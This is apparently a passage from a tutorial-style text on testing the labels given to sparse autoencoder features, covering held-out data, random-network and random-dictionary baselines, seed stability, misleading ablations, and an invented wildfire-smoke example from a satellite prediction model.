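| Control | Claim it can refute | Result that would count against the name |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | It fires on the named thing beyond the data examined | Recall drops in new years, regions or families |
| Hard negatives | It fires on little else | A "hurricane" feature fires on winter storms with equally strong spin |
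| Matched background | It fires on little else | A "zinc-binding cysteine" feature fires at zinc sites no more often than random cysteines would |
| Untrained control | The model learned to represent the named thing | A network with random weights yields an equally good feature |
| Another seed for the SAE | The feature is one of the model's own units | A retrained dictionary has no similar feature |
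| Ablation and steering | The model uses the feature as the name implies | The output does not change, or changes just as much for unrelated things |

Hard negatives and matched backgrounds can both reveal that a name is too narrow, because the feature also fires on things outside it. Neither can reveal that a name is too broad, which shows up as low recall. A hard negative is useful when the researcher already has a rival name in mind. A matched background shows how much of the match between a feature and its name comes from something simpler, as it did for the zinc features in Boltz-1. In the Evo 2 study by Lindsey and colleagues, the prophage feature worked well in some genomes and poorly in others, which is why new data should include unfamiliar cases.

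The untrained control and the second seed do not test whether the name correctly describes when the feature fires. The features that tracked single amino acids in Simon and Zou's shuffled network would still be useful to someone who only wanted to find those amino acids.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Feature descriptions written by a language model can score well even when there is little to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which words activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models, especially at larger sizes.

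Features from random networks mostly fired on one word or a few, while those from trained networks fired on a wider variety of words in later layers. The score didn't reflect this difference because a description like "fires on the word *river*" is as easy to verify as a description of an abstract idea.

Other untrained controls have distinguished trained networks from random ones much more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Simon and Zou found no matches with biological annotations after shuffling ESM-2's weights. Both studies looked for specific concepts, and a feature in a random network is less likely to match one of those than to fit any description at all.

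Besides randomising all the weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block of the network, shuffling the labels, or using a copy from partway through training as a control. Some of these take very little compute. If the real network is no different from 20 random versions, it has a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all, which is just below 5%.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but made parts of the SAE random. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at least 0.8. In the third, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, at random values. The table compares fully trained SAEs with the best results from these baselines.

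| Test on a language model | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activity that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise changes to the model's factual answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Both baselines with random directions also had fully trained encoders, so training could still shape when each feature fires, which is what most names describe. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored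 above 0.7.

Across two language models and three repeats, the trained SAEs did better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 on changing answers. The results therefore do not show that training an SAE achieves nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap on each measure.

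A further experiment used artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. All four kinds of SAE trained on it reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active. If real networks behave the same way, an SAE is least likely to have a clean feature for something rare, such as a tropical cyclone.

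Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on the image-text model CLIP by looking at pictures that activated each feature to different degrees. At two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts, but many features at the other two layers were ambiguous.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 entries shared just 30% of their features when only their random starting points differed. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses.

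In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in hardly any. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching methods, so the 30% and 75% figures are not directly comparable.

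The unstable features fired less often, and removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run, so they were not just noise. Each SAE divided that region differently, much as two people can record the same wind differently. If one records its northward and eastward parts and the other its north-eastward and north-westward parts, both records contain the same information, but no column in one matches a column in the other. A feature that fails to reappear may therefore reflect something real in the network without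 being one of its natural units.

Discarding every unstable feature could also lose good names. In Boltz-1, the features with the most specific names were less stable than many that simply tracked an amino acid.

### Why steering can succeed under a wrong name

Intervening on a feature can change the output as the feature's name predicts even if the name is inaccurate. The feature may lie close to the relevant direction, it may affect a broader property, or later layers may turn a crude change into a realistic result. Korznikov and colleagues' editing test required changing the country a model gives for Paris without changing the language it gives for the people there. A baseline whose directions stayed near their random starting points did this as well as a fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE).

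A failed intervention can also mislead. A feature may be important in the intact network even if ablating it doesn't change the output, because other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer in a language model, another layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons often accounted for most of a layer's compensation, although many others changed slightly.

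Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is present before anyone removes anything. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's value and measured how much other units contributed to the correct verdict:

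contribution = *own* + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. The constant *own* is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ measures how the unit responds to the core. With the false discovery rate controlled, 68 of 81 units had a reliable γ. For 52 of these, γ was negative, so the unit opposed the core, and did so less as the core weakened.

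Suppose the core adds 4 points to the verdict and one such counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Removing the core's information also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the total falls to 0. The experimenter measures a drop of 3, although the core contributed 4. If the counterweight then started adding points to the verdict, the drop would be even smaller.

Setting a neuron to zero may not remove its information. If a neuron has a value of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero moves it twice as far from neutral towards "false" as the false statement would. This is less of a problem for SAE features, which are already zero on most inputs.

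Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". Yet some had no effect on the verdict in the intact model, and others opposed the correct verdict. In Qwen, one neuron's contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the researchers pushed the core further from its normal value. Someone who tested this neuron only in the altered network would misidentify its role. Researchers could make the same mistake when they name neurons in robot models by comparing the neurons' weights with the model's vocabulary, although nobody has shown that counterweights of this kind exist in robot, protein or weather models.

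*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the related problem of several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. Removing one then changes nothing, and incompatible explanations can pass the same test. More varied interventions help, particularly when rival names predict different outputs. Simon and Zou's glycine experiment worked because the name "repeating glycine" predicted a change three places along the protein, while "glycine" did not.

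### An invented example: wildfire smoke or haze

In this invented example, a model predicts tomorrow's satellite image from today's, and researchers train an SAE with 10,000 features on its activity. The 20 images that most strongly activate feature 2071 show grey plumes over burning forests in the western United States. A language model labels the feature "wildfire smoke".

The researchers test the label on 100,000 summer images of the same region, from years they did not use to choose the label. Smoke appears in 1,000 of the images. The feature fires on 1,000 images, 750 of which show smoke, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If it fired on 1,000 images at random, about ten of them would show smoke.

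They then look at the 250 false alarms. In 140 of them, a grey layer covers the ground but there is no record of a fire. The annotators may have missed some smoke, or the feature may respond to haze, meaning any thin layer of particles that blurs the ground. Most haze in this region in summer is smoke, so both "smoke" and "haze" fit. "Dry forested hills" is another possible name, because most of the fires burn there.

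Before collecting more data, the researchers write down what the two main names predict for six groups of 200 new images from North America. They then measure the feature's activation on each group.

| Images | "Wildfire smoke" | "Haze" | Share on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke over farmland, far from the fire | fires | fires | 76% |
| The same forests on clear days | silent | silent | 2% |
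| City pollution, with no fire within 500 km | silent | fires | 71% |
| Desert dust | silent | fires | 8% |
| Smoke over the sea | fires | fires | 11% |
| Thin cloud | silent | silent | 4% |

All six shares should be within 12 percentage points of the true values, with 95% probability, according to Yan and colleagues' formula. The city images refute the name "wildfire smoke", and the dust images "haze". The images of smoke over the sea count against both names. The images of clear forests rule out "dry forested hills".

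To find out whether the model uses feature 2071, the researchers set it to zero and look at the predicted images. The predicted grey layer becomes 30% weaker on days with smoke over land and 28% weaker on days with city pollution, but hardly changes on days with dust. The model therefore seems to use the feature the same way for smoke and pollution. In a copy of the model with random weights, the best feature for grey layers over land has an F1 of only 0.2. Four of five retrained SAEs contain a feature similar to 2071.

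"Grey haze over land" fits all these results, but the researchers chose that name after seeing them. They therefore make new predictions and test it on images from Europe. The feature fires on 73% of images with smoke over land and 69% of those with city pollution, compared with 10% for dust and 9% for smoke over the sea. A fire service that had relied on the original name would have received false alarms on most smoggy days. The researchers replace it with this entry:

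> Feature 2071: grey haze over land, from smoke or pollution. It fires on roughly 70–75% of such images, and on about 10% of images that show dust or smoke over the sea. The evidence comes from daytime images of North America and Europe. None comes from images of snow-covered ground, night images or other satellites.
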